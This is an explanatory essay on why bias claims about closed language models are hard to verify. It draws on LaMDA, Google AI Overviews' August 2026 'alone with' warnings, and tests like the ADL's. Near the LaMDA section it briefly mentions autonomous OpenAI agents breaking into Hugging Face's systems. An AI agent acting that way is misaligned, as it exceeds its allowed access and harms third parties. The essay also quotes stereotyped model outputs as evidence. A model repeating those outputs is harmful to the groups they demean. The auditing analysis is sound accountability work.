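# Why It Is Hard to Verify Claims That a Closed Language Model Is Racist or Misogynistic

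## What does it mean to say that a language model is racist or misogynistic?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train language models on very large collections of human writing and use them to build chatbots, search summaries and writing assistants. Some of that writing expresses contempt for Black people, Muslims, women and others, and a model can reproduce it. Users regularly publish answers they find racist or misogynistic, and companies often reply that the examples are contrived, outdated or unrepresentative. Often both are right, because the user is talking about one answer and the company is talking about the model's typical answers.

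The dispute is hardest to settle when the model is closed, meaning that its maker does not publish its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders can query some closed models through a website or a paid interface, but they cannot query others at all. An open-weight model is easier to check because anyone can download it, keep a copy and repeat a test years later. Many of the most widely used models are closed, including the one behind Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written search summaries that drew reports of this kind in August 2026.

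### How a model produces an answer

According to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), a language model's core training task is to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Google's LaMDA, a family of conversational models from 2021 and 2022, is a convenient example because its makers described it in unusual detail. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report training it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

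When a user sends a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 of them in LaMDA). The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … and so on to the last token.

Because the software picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. Suppose one answer in a hundred to some prompt contains a sexist remark. Someone who sends the prompt five times has about a 5% chance of seeing such a remark, compared with about 63% for someone who sends it a hundred times. A user who has a screenshot of the remark and an engineer who cannot reproduce it may therefore both be reporting honestly.

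The rule for drawing answers also matters, because a different rule applied to the same weights could produce a different share of offensive answers. The basic version of LaMDA considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, wrote 16 complete candidate answers, and returned the one that scored best on likelihood and length. Bias can also lie entirely in how often a model says something. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as CEOs when the conversation turns to management. Each of its answers could look unobjectionable, and the bias would show only in a count over many answers.

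### The model and the product around it

Users interact with a product, and the model is one part of it. The company that runs the product usually places a system prompt before the user's text, with instructions that the user often cannot see. It may also add search results or details about the user saved from earlier conversations. A filter may then block or replace the answer. Any of these parts can add a racist remark to an answer or remove one.

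The finished LaMDA discarded candidate answers whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by quality. It could also query a search system, a calculator and a translator, and use the results to rewrite its draft. But when Google collected conversations to train the safety filter, it told participants that they would be chatting with a bot with no safety filters active. A count of offensive answers in those conversations could not be used to measure how often the filtered system gave them.

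Mökander and colleagues therefore separate audits of a model from audits of the applications that companies build on it. An audit is a systematic test against a stated standard, normally by someone other than the maker. Racist answers from a chatbot may be caused by a bad system prompt rather than the model, and a filter may block racist answers that the model would otherwise give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem in tests for dangerous capabilities, where safeguards in the released product can hide what the underlying model can do.

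### Five claims behind one accusation

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write a reference for an engineer called Maria, and the answer includes the sentence "She copes well with technical work for a woman." The manager posts a screenshot and comments that the chatbot is sexist. People often disagree about whether an answer is sexist, but this one is crude enough to leave little doubt. The comment about the chatbot could still mean at least five things.

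The narrowest claim is an existence claim, that the model produced this answer at least once. One authentic instance proves it, however rare the answer may be. The evidence is the complete conversation, the product, the date and, if the manager can find it, the model identifier, which is the name of the particular version. The earlier turns matter because the manager might have asked for a parody of a sexist boss. Failing to get the same answer again is weak evidence against the claim, because sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. The company cannot refute the claim by calling the answer unrepresentative, because the manager has not yet claimed that it is typical.

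A claim of rate says that such answers turn up in a given share of conversations. It needs a denominator, and the denominator depends on what people ask:

rate = the sum, over all kinds of prompt, of (share of that kind in real use × chance of a sexist answer to it).

Outsiders can estimate the chance for any prompt they think of by sending it many times. The shares, or prompt mix, are in the company's usage logs, which record real conversations. Suppose 2% of references for women engineers contain a remark like the one about Maria, and one conversation in 10,000 asks for such a reference. The overall rate is then two in a million, or 200 sexist references a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The company can truthfully call these references extremely rare, even though critics are also right that they occur every day.

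Suppose the manager now asks for a reference for Mark and changes nothing else in the prompt. This is a paired-prompt test, and it checks for disparity, meaning that the model treats otherwise identical people differently. There can be a disparity even if neither reference contains anything offensive. If 62% of 200 references for Mark mention technical skill, and 48% of 200 for Maria do, the gap is 14 percentage points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10. With only 20 references for each, chance could produce a gap of 30. Insults have to be tested for separately, because a model that demeaned Maria and Mark equally would show no gap.

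Researchers often use a broader measure. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define the fairness gap of a program that makes predictions as the absolute difference between its average prediction for one group and its average for another. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same idea, which it calls demographic parity, to language models that outsiders can only query. These averages do not hold everything else equal. If the women in a test set have shorter careers than the men, that difference may produce the gap, even if the program would treat a woman and a man with the same career alike. An auditor may therefore be right that there is a gap, and the company may also be right that its program treats identical people identically.

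A claim that one chatbot is more racist or misogynistic than another requires the same prompts, number of tries, period and judge for both models. It must also specify the mix of prompts, because the ranking can depend on it. Suppose model A gives sexist answers to 2% of requests for references and 0.1% of requests for jokes, while model B gives them to 1% and 4%. If nine in ten requests are for references and the rest are for jokes, A is worse, at 1.8% against 1.3%. If nine in ten are for jokes, B is worse, at 3.7% against 0.3%. If a published ranking omits how its compilers chose the prompts, a reader can learn little from it about which chatbot to expect to be worse for their own use.

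The most ambitious claim is about why the model produces biased output. The company may have trained it on decades of job references written by sexist managers, or the system prompt may include an instruction to use a "traditional" tone. To test either explanation, someone has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same and run the prompts again. Whoever controls the system prompt can delete a line in a minute, but retraining a large model without some of its data is so expensive that even the company may never do it.

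Examining a suspected cause gives weaker evidence than changing it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on developers' other choices, so examining the data alone cannot show how a model behaves. They add that testing a model's answers cannot reveal its developers' intent, which matters for assigning blame under much of US law. As an example of a hidden cause, they cite Facebook's ranking program, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes and so amplified emotional posts. The company did not detect the resulting problems until 2019, and the public learned of them from a whistleblower in 2021.

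### What each level of access can test

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Black-box access means that an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access means that the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and then examining every component. Two more distinctions matter for claims about racism and misogyny. One is between the consumer product and the API, the paid interface through which programs send prompts. The other is between access to the model and access to the records of its use.

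| Access | Existence | Rate in real use | Disparity | Comparison | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only on someone else's word | No | No | No | No |
| Consumer product | Yes | No, only for the tester's own prompts | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, between products, on the tester's prompts | No |
| API | Yes, for the API version | No, only for the tester's own prompts | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, on the tester's prompts | Hints, if the tester can vary the system prompt |
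| Usage logs | Yes, for recorded conversations | Yes | Partly, because real requests differ in many ways at once | Only with logs from both companies | Rarely |
| Internals (weights, training data, system prompt) | Shows what the model can produce | Only together with logs | Yes | Only with similar access to both models | Best chance |

Access that is enough to check one row of the table is not always enough to check another. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how probable the sentence about Maria is after a given prompt, but not how many people send that prompt. Logs let an auditor count such sentences without showing what causes the model to produce them. Disparities are also hard to establish from logs, because real users who ask about Maria and about Mark seldom use the same words, and the company may not know its users' race or sex.

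The consumer product is the natural version to test because most people use it, but it is hard to test well. It can carry stored details from one conversation into the next, which spoils a comparison between two prompts that should differ only in a name. Charnock and colleagues note that message limits may also keep testers from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. An API eases the message limits, but its answers may differ from the ones consumers get. How much each further level of access adds depends on the task.

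### LaMDA, a model that outsiders could not query

For more than a year, LaMDA was in the top row of the table. The public could read about it but could not use it. Google's *LaMDA: our breakthrough conversation technology*, the May 2021 post that presented the model, conceded that models trained on language can internalise biases and mirror hateful speech. Almost everything outsiders knew about LaMDA's own prejudices came from the company's publications and one employee.

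The employee was Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. He is better known for his belief that LaMDA was sentient, but he began talking to it in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it used discriminatory or hate speech, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) in the Washington Post. He later told Futurism, a technology news site, that he took LaMDA through many activities and conversations, noted whatever he found problematic and passed it to the team that built the model so that they could retrain it.

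Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality rules, and later fired him. At the end of July he told a reporter that LaMDA was "pretty racist". Business Insider (2022), in *An engineer who was fired by Google says its AI chatbot is 'pretty racist'*, printed two of the answers he recalled. When he pressed the bot for an impression of a Black man from Georgia, it produced "Let's go get some fried chicken and waffles." When he asked about different religious groups, it produced "Muslims are more violent than Christians." Google replied that LaMDA had gone through 11 ethics reviews and that a research paper described its responsible development. The reply, as Business Insider reported it, neither confirmed nor disputed the two answers.

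Lemoine's account is some evidence that LaMDA gave such answers at least once, since his job was to look for them. But it lacks the full conversations, the exact prompts and the version of the model. That version may well have been gone by July, because the purpose of Lemoine's reports was to have the team change it. Critics could also object that he asked for an impression to elicit a stereotype, though his question about religions, as he recounts it, was much plainer. Neither answer shows how often LaMDA responded this way, or whether it was worse than other models of the time.

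Lemoine also claimed that the cause was a lack of diversity among the engineers and the absence of many communities and cultures from the data. Thoppilan and colleagues report that over 90% of LaMDA's training text was in English, which gives some support to his point about the data. But that figure doesn't show that broader data would have changed either answer, and no outsider could run the experiment to find out.

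The paper that Google cited in its defence could not settle the matter either. Thoppilan and colleagues had written rules that forbade, among other things, slurs, hateful stereotypes and statements that one group is inferior to another. They tested the model on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke it, and had three crowdworkers judge each response. But they merged all the rules into one safety score, so a racial slur lowered it in the same way as investment advice, which the rules also forbade. They call this merging a key limitation. The paper shows that training improved safety overall, but not how often LaMDA produced racist answers, even to hostile prompts. Google had also told the participants that it would not release the conversations.

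At least one outsider did get access to LaMDA. In early June 2022, Lemoine invited Tiku to type to it herself. Her first attempt brought stiff, mechanical replies, but the conversation flowed on the second, when she followed his guidance on how to phrase her messages. The exchanges she published are about personhood and climate change, so they don't help settle whether LaMDA was racist, but they do show how much its replies depended on the person asking. Google said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'...* (2022) that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with the system. Outsiders had no comparable set of conversations to examine.

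Google began giving the public limited access to LaMDA in late August 2022 through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a waiting list. 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* reports that the app offered three narrow demonstrations, one of them a conversation about dogs, and ran the latest version of LaMDA after what Google called "key safety improvements". A sceptic who signed up to check Lemoine's two answers would have been testing a different version of the model in a much more restrictive product.

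Leading laboratories still have unreleased models in 2026. As in 2022, an accusation that one of them is racist would rest on what the company chooses to publish and what its employees are willing to say. Even outsiders whom a company lets in may not be able to query the relevant model. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could strike non-public information from their report, and they could not query the main model involved.

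## What does a shocking example prove?

Unlike LaMDA, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, were open to anyone with a web browser. In August 2026 people noticed that some of these summaries changed when a search named certain groups. Someone who typed that they were alone with a Muslim, an Indian or an African might see advice to get to safety or call the emergency services. Critics rarely have stronger evidence than this, because journalists and a researcher could repeat the searches and Google soon agreed that something was wrong. Even so, nobody outside Google can now find out how often the warnings appeared, or why.

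### The "alone with" searches

A Reddit user showed that AI Overviews gave very different answers depending on which group a search named, and an Instagram post drew attention to the answer for "am alone with a muslim". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots that set this search beside one about an Israeli. In them, the answer about the Israeli was markedly different from the one about the Muslim, which told users who felt unsafe or faced an emergency to leave the area or call 911.

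Taken alone, the advice in the first screenshot is sensible, and it makes no claim about Muslims. It looks prejudiced because nothing in the search except the person's religion could have suggested danger, and because the other search got different advice. So even the claim that Google gave one prejudiced answer needed two answers as evidence, and these two searches were not closely matched, since one named a religion and the other a nationality. Islam Channel also prints the word "Israeli" in quotation marks, which tell Google to look for an exact match. If the user typed them into the search box, the searches differed in more than the group they named.

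Journalists at Futurism then ran their own searches. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported on 20 August that "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. The answer included a caveat that being alone with someone is a concern only if you feel threatened, but more emergency steps followed it. "Indian" and several other nationalities drew similar warnings. By contrast, a search about a Briton produced a suggestion to make a cup of tea, according to the Euronews article *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026).

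This retest was much stronger evidence than another screenshot from a stranger. Once people with no connection to the first poster had seen the same kind of answer on their own computers, forgery and odd account settings were no longer likely explanations. But a retest doesn't establish how often such answers appear unless the testers count every search, including those that return harmless answers.

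Mitra (2026), an information retrieval researcher in Montreal, partly reproduced the result. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, he reports getting the warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". His comparison is better controlled than the one in the first screenshots because it changes only the religion. But he acknowledges that other users had reported harmful answers for other religions and identities. He suggests that the answers varied with the place, time and user, and perhaps because Google generates them partly at random.

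Google replied on X on 20 August that the results "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. This reply made the screenshots more credible than any outside test could, because Google can check what its own system returns. But Google didn't concede racial bias. According to Hajdari, it said that the answers depended on the exact search and were not specific to any one group. The second statement would be true if searches about Africans, Indians, Pakistanis and Algerians all returned warnings. To rebut the accusation, Google would have to show that searches about Britons and Norwegians returned them about as often.

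Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. This is plausible, since a frightened person might well type something similar. But the search about a Briton also contained "alone", and the response was about tea. Either the flag depended partly on the group, or another part of the system determined the response after the flag was set off.

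One observation does support Google's explanation. According to Shopifreaks, the searches about nationalities gave neutral results after Futurism contacted the company, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach still drew the warning. Virginia Beach residents are not an ethnic group, so at least some of the warnings had nothing to do with ethnicity. Google could test the explanation properly by switching off the flag and repeating the searches, while outsiders could only vary the wording and guess at the cause.

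### What the repair left uncertain

The repair seems to have been incomplete. On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches in French. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), an article for the French technology site Next, gives the wording. The summary for an Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to your intuition if you felt unsafe. The summary for an Algerian gave the police number and another for emergency text messages in its second sentence. The repair may not have reached French, or she may have recorded the video before it, since the posting date is only the latest possible date for the searches.

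By 26 August, Hajdari writes, the news site HuffPost found that the same prompts no longer produced the same results. Google's system instead asked for more context or gave generic replies. A day later, Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) described a test by Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, in which searches about Indian, Colombian and South African men drew safety warnings. The broadcaster had also tried searches about German and British men. Both reports could be accurate, because the testers may have searched on different days, in different countries or in different words. But a reader can't tell from them whether Google had fixed the problem by a given day.

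Even the order of events is easy to get wrong. Hajdari writes that users began their tests on 23 August, the day of the French video, but Futurism's article and Google's reply had both come out on the 20th. She also reports an exception found by HuffPost, in which a search about a Haitian returned the answer that nationality made no difference to the situation. Her article does not date this search, so we can't tell whether it came before or after the repair. An answer from before the repair would count against the simple theory that the system warned about every poor or mostly Black country, while a later one would show only that the repair worked.

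Similar reports continued in other languages. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) described searches in Russian for "I'm alone with…". Searches about a Belarusian returned friendly suggestions for spending time together. Searches about an Avar, a member of a Muslim people from the Caucasus, returned advice to go somewhere crowded or seek help. The answer about Uzbeks had changed in late September from warnings to remarks about hospitality and traditions. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government and is a weak source on an American company, so its account needs an independent retest. The old answer about Uzbeks, however, could no longer be retested within days.

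Google has made narrow repairs before. After an investigation found misleading medical advice in AI Overviews, the company removed the summaries for certain searches about liver tests, but only for the specific phrases that critics had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). A published phrase is therefore a poor test of whether a problem persists, because the company is most likely to have repaired that phrase. Virginia Beach and the searches in French and Russian were better choices.

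Saliou's own test went beyond AI Overviews to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tried and disfavoured several African ones, to varying degrees, and presented Roma people as dangerous. This makes it less likely that a faulty flag in Google Search explains everything. However, as Hajdari notes, only Gemini responded to the bare statement, and the other two needed a direct question. The results are therefore better evidence of disparity within each chatbot than of how the three rank.

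By September, after only a few days, the original behaviour was gone, at least for the best-known phrases in English. AI Overviews does not show users a version name or let them use an earlier version. Screenshots still show that the warnings existed, and the agreement between testers makes a disparity likely. But nobody can now repeat each August search a few hundred times on the original system to learn how large the disparity was, or whether "African" drew more warnings than "man" or "stranger". Models also change over months, which affects audits more widely.

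### What a screenshot can leave out

Screenshots are still the usual evidence, and they are easy to forge. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, which will look perfect because only the words have changed. Viewers also can't see other information that could change what the screenshot means.

| What the viewer cannot see | How it can mislead | What would help |
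|---|---|---|
| Forgery | The model never produced the words | A retest by someone unconnected, or confirmation from the company |
| Earlier turns | The user had asked for a parody, or spent an hour steering the conversation | The whole conversation |
| Custom instructions | The user had told the chatbot to answer as a bigoted character | The same prompt from a new account |
| Personalisation | The product used the user's history or saved details | The same prompt from several accounts, or signed out |
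| Location and language | Users elsewhere get a different answer | A record of the country, language, date and time |
| Discarded attempts | The user tried 200 times and kept the worst answer | A log of every attempt |

How much each row matters depends on the product. With a chatbot, the main worries are earlier turns and custom instructions. An AI Overview answers a single search, so location matters more. The August answers visibly depended on it. Futurism's gave the American emergency number, 911, while the French summary gave 17 for the police and 114 for text messages. A video of someone typing the search, like Alicia C'est Tout's, is harder to forge than a still picture and shows what happened just before the answer appeared, but it can't show any searches she made before she started recording.

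Small differences in wording also cause arguments. In *And because I had to try it…*, posted in an anonymous forum thread, Abyssian shared an answer from Google's AI about a white man. Another user objected that Abyssian had dropped the word "big" and changed "guy" to "man", and posted a different result from Gemini. Both could have been telling the truth, since they had run different tests. A third person could have noticed the difference only because both users had given their exact wording.

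Usually only the company can confirm afterwards that its model gave a particular answer, and it has an interest in the result. In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, users shared many absurd examples, including advice to eat rocks and glue. According to The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*, Google replied that a "very large number" of them were fake and admitted that others were real. The article also paraphrases Google as saying that most of the screenshots were fake, which is a much stronger claim. To check either version, an outsider would need a list of the examples Google examined and its verdict on each.

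Google took the genuine examples seriously. Windows Central's *Google shifts blame for erroneous AI Overviews spectacle to a 'data void'* reports that the company blamed faked screenshots and a shortage of web pages on odd topics, but still made a dozen technical improvements. The episode is a good reason to doubt any single screenshot, but it doesn't justify dismissing a complaint that other people can reproduce, which is why Futurism's retest mattered so much in 2026.

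### How many tries did it take?

A genuine screenshot with a complete record of the conversation can still mislead if the user made many attempts and posted one. Let p be the chance of a bad answer on each try. The chance that one try comes out clean is 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So

chance of at least one bad answer in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

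If p is 1 in 1,000, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer, and three thousand have a 95% chance. Few people would send the same prompt three thousand times, but a crowd can easily make that many attempts. If 10,000 people each try ten times to embarrass a chatbot, their 100,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing an answer that appears once in 100,000. Because only people who get a shocking answer have anything to post, one shocking screenshot in a popular feed is compatible with almost any value of p.

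The Reddit user may have tried dozens of phrases before finding one that worked, but Futurism's journalists could start from a phrase that somebody else had chosen. If the warning about Muslims had appeared in only one search in a hundred, Mitra would have had a 3% chance of seeing it within his first three searches, and the chance of two independent testers both seeing it within three searches each would have been less than one in a thousand. Unless the testers made many more attempts than their accounts suggest, the warnings must have been common for the phrases they tried. Their tests don't show how common such warnings were for phrases that nobody published.

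Comparisons also allow selection, because the person posting can choose which pair to show. An unbiased system that attached a safety warning to 30% of "alone with" searches at random would flag a search about an Algerian but not one about an Italian 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). One video of two searches could easily show such a coincidence. Mitra's result, a warning for one particular religion but not the other two, would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

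Coincidence is a much worse explanation for the August reports as a whole. Testers in several countries found that Google gave warnings about Africans, South Asians and Algerians, and pleasantries about Britons, Italians and Norwegians. If the warnings had fallen at random, some of those tests should have shown the reverse. A sceptic could reply that some did, but nobody posted them. Posts alone can't rule this out, but testers could if they announced their list of groups in advance and then published every result.

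The same arithmetic limits what a company can prove by producing clean answers. Suppose that an engineer sends n prompts and gets no bad answer. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A demonstration with 50 clean answers rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6%, and one with a thousand rules out rates above 0.3%. To show that bad answers occur less than once in a million, a company would need about three million answers, all of them clean. Even then, the result would apply only to prompts like those it had sent, so three million clean answers to questions about recipes would not show how the model responds when someone types that they are alone with an Indian.

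A clean retest can still be good evidence that something has changed. Suppose that HuffPost repeated ten searches on 26 August and saw no warnings. If warnings had previously appeared in half of such searches, ten clean results would have had a chance of about one in a thousand, so the system had almost certainly improved. But ten clean results are also compatible with warnings in one in four searches on average, so the retest would be very weak evidence that the warnings had stopped entirely.

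These figures all assume that the tries are independent, but in a search engine they may not be. If Google stores an answer and shows it to the next person who types the same words, a thousand repetitions could amount to a single try. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading their searches over several days and places.

### What people actually ask

Even testers who avoid all these traps and measure p accurately for each prompt still need the prompt mix to work out the rate in real use.

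Take a chatbot that gives a bad answer to 20% of hostile prompts, meaning prompts that try to provoke one, and to 0.01% of ordinary prompts. If 0.1% of all prompts are hostile, the overall rate is

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%.

If 2% are hostile, it is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.01% ≈ 0.41%.

The overall rate is nearly fourteen times higher in the second case, although the model is the same. An auditor who tested it with equal numbers of hostile and ordinary prompts would find bad answers 10% of the time. The auditor could publish 10%, the company could reply with 0.03%, and both figures would be correct. Outsiders can't convert one into the other without knowing the true share of hostile prompts, which comes from the company's usage logs.

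The overall rate also combines people who try to provoke bad answers with people who don't. In the first case about two-thirds of the bad answers go to people who were trying to get them, and in the second case about 98% do. An ordinary user has the same one-in-10,000 chance of an unprovoked insult in both cases, and that is probably the figure most users care about. A company can fairly point out that most of its chatbot's racist answers go to provocateurs, but a careful company would publish separate rates for the two groups.

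Publicity also changes what people search for. Presumably very few people typed "I'm alone with a Norwegian" into Google before August 2026, but many did after the story broke, to see what would happen. A count of warnings from the last week of August would therefore have exaggerated how many Google showed in a normal week, and a count from July might have found hardly any such searches.

Google has long defended itself by citing the size of its service. AARP, an American organisation for older people, asked Google about errors in AI Overviews. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* quotes a representative as saying that with billions of queries a day there are "bound to be some oddities". That is true, but a warning that reliably appears when a search names Algerians is a pattern, even if the search is rare.

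### When is it fair to call a prompt contrived?

Companies often reply to critical tests by saying that the prompts were contrived. Google did so in July 2026, a month before the "alone with" searches, in a dispute about children's safety. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had tested AI Overviews and AI Mode, a more chatbot-like version of Google Search. The testers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's explicit-results filter on, and analysed more than 2,100 AI answers, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*. They rated both features an "unacceptable risk" for children.

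According to *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026), Google responded that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that did not reflect how people use Search. The company said it could not replicate or verify many of the answers, and objected that the report criticised Search even where Search had shown web links and no AI answer.

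Google's failure to replicate is weaker evidence than it sounds. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that the AI features answered the same question differently from one search to the next, so an engineer who tries a query only a few times can easily miss a bad answer. Google's case would be stronger if it had published how many times it tried each query, from what kind of account and on what date.

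The complaint that the queries were unlike real use is valid if the report is read as a measure of what usually happens to a child on Google. Testers selected the 2,600 searches, so the results can't show what share of children's searches go wrong. The objection about web links matters here too, because a failure rate per search and a failure rate per AI answer have different denominators.

Other findings don't depend on how typical the queries were. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that both features recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been out of service since 2023. Searches that lead to this recommendation may be rare, but the people who make them need a working number. AI Mode also completed every homework assignment that the testers gave it, and children probably ask for help with homework often.

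Google's complaint about ambiguity is strongest for the tests of mental health crises. A remark about skipping dinner could come from someone with an eating disorder or from someone who had a late lunch. The researchers, quoted by Axios, accepted that many prompts about mental health do not call for a crisis referral, but said that Google caught the clear cases only some of the time. A reader can judge who is right only by reading the individual prompts and deciding which were clear.

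A system that shows emergency numbers at the slightest hint of danger will miss fewer people in trouble, but it will also attach alarming advice to more harmless searches. Critics faulted Google in July for overlooking signs of a crisis and in August for treating a person's nationality as a sign of one. No public evidence shows that the July criticism led to the August answers. But the trade-off can't excuse those answers, because a cautious system could have given the same safety advice about a Briton as about an African.

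For the same reason, calling the "alone with" searches contrived would have been a poor defence. The phrase is an odd thing to type into a search engine, but it was equally odd in the searches about Britons, so the oddness can't explain the difference between the answers. The defence would work against a claim about rates, such as that AI Overviews routinely warned the public about Indians. It would also have more force if searches like "I'm alone with an Indian" had asked for a stereotype, as Blake Lemoine arguably did when he asked LaMDA to do an impression of a Black man from Georgia.

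Meta and Google made a related objection to a much larger test in March 2025. *Generating Hate*, by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, examined OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The League asked each model how far it agreed with a series of statements, including conspiracy theories about Jews and claims about Israel. It collected 8,600 answers from each model, 34,400 in all, and concluded that all four showed anti-Jewish and anti-Israel bias and that Llama did worst.

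Meta replied that people usually ask AI tools open-ended questions, which leave room for nuance, and don't make them choose from a fixed list of answers. Google made a similar complaint and added that the League had tested a developer version of Gemini, not the consumer product.

Both companies had a point. A model that has to choose between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" may pick an answer that it would never give unprompted in a conversation, or would give only with corrections. Collecting thousands of answers doesn't solve this problem, because it can make the estimate for a particular set of questions very precise without making those questions typical. Google's point about versions is also fair if the accusation is that Gemini's ordinary users receive antisemitic answers.

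The objections are weaker against narrower claims. The test used the same format for all four models, so the format alone doesn't explain why Llama scored worse than the others, although the ranking might change with open-ended questions. Developers build products with the developer version of Gemini, and some of those products have a model choose from a list, for example to sort comments or score job applications. For those products, the test may be closer to real use than a friendly conversation would be.

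Outsiders can also test Meta's objection. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone who thinks the multiple-choice format produced the bias can download the version the League used, put the same statements to it as open-ended questions and publish every answer. Google's objection is harder to check, because outsiders can repeat the test on Gemini only while Google still offers the version the League tested.

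## Who or what decides that an answer is racist or misogynistic?

The Anti-Defamation League could count answers easily because it made each model choose from a fixed list. Chatbots normally answer in free text, so someone has to decide which answers are sexist before anyone can say that 2% of them are. Auditors use human raters, a program called a toxicity classifier, or another language model to decide. All three make mistakes, and when offensive answers are rare, the mistakes can outnumber them.

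### Toxicity, hate speech and stereotypes

Many published scores measure toxicity, which is not the same as racism or misogyny. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, because it discriminates against people as members of a group, such as a race or religion. It can also be polite. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implicit hate speech" for hate that contains no slurs or other openly hateful words.

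Stereotype tests use another rule. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two named employees on a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and ask which of them lacked the stamina. The description doesn't reveal who was exhausted, so the neutral answer is that nobody can tell, and picking either employee counts as biased.

These rules can give different verdicts on the same answer:

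| Answer | Toxic? | Hate speech? | Stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is a stupid question." | Yes | No | No |
| "She copes well with technical work for a woman." | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| A polite argument that Muslims should not be allowed to vote | Arguable | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A history lesson that quotes a racial slur to condemn it | No | No | No |

A chatbot can be sexist even if its toxicity rate is low, and a high rate may only show that it swears. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Some of them presented the toxicity score alone as a measure of hate speech or of language model safety. Tests that compare a model's decisions, such as which applicant it recommends, avoid this problem because they don't need a toxicity score.

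### Human raters

Researchers usually check classifiers and language models against human raters. In a typical study, several people score each text, and the researchers convert the scores into a yes or no. For *ModelCitizens*, for example, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 texts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Each text received six ratings, half of them from members of the group it concerned. The scale ran from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

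Members and non-members of the group a text was about reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the texts. If these texts had been a chatbot's answers, switching raters would have changed its toxicity rate by less than 27.5 percentage points, because the disagreements ran in both directions. Non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in texts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people, but they tended to miss harm in texts about Asians. The texts came from a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, so raters would probably disagree less about a chatbot's everyday answers.

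Simple percentages exaggerate how well raters agree, because two people who guessed would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

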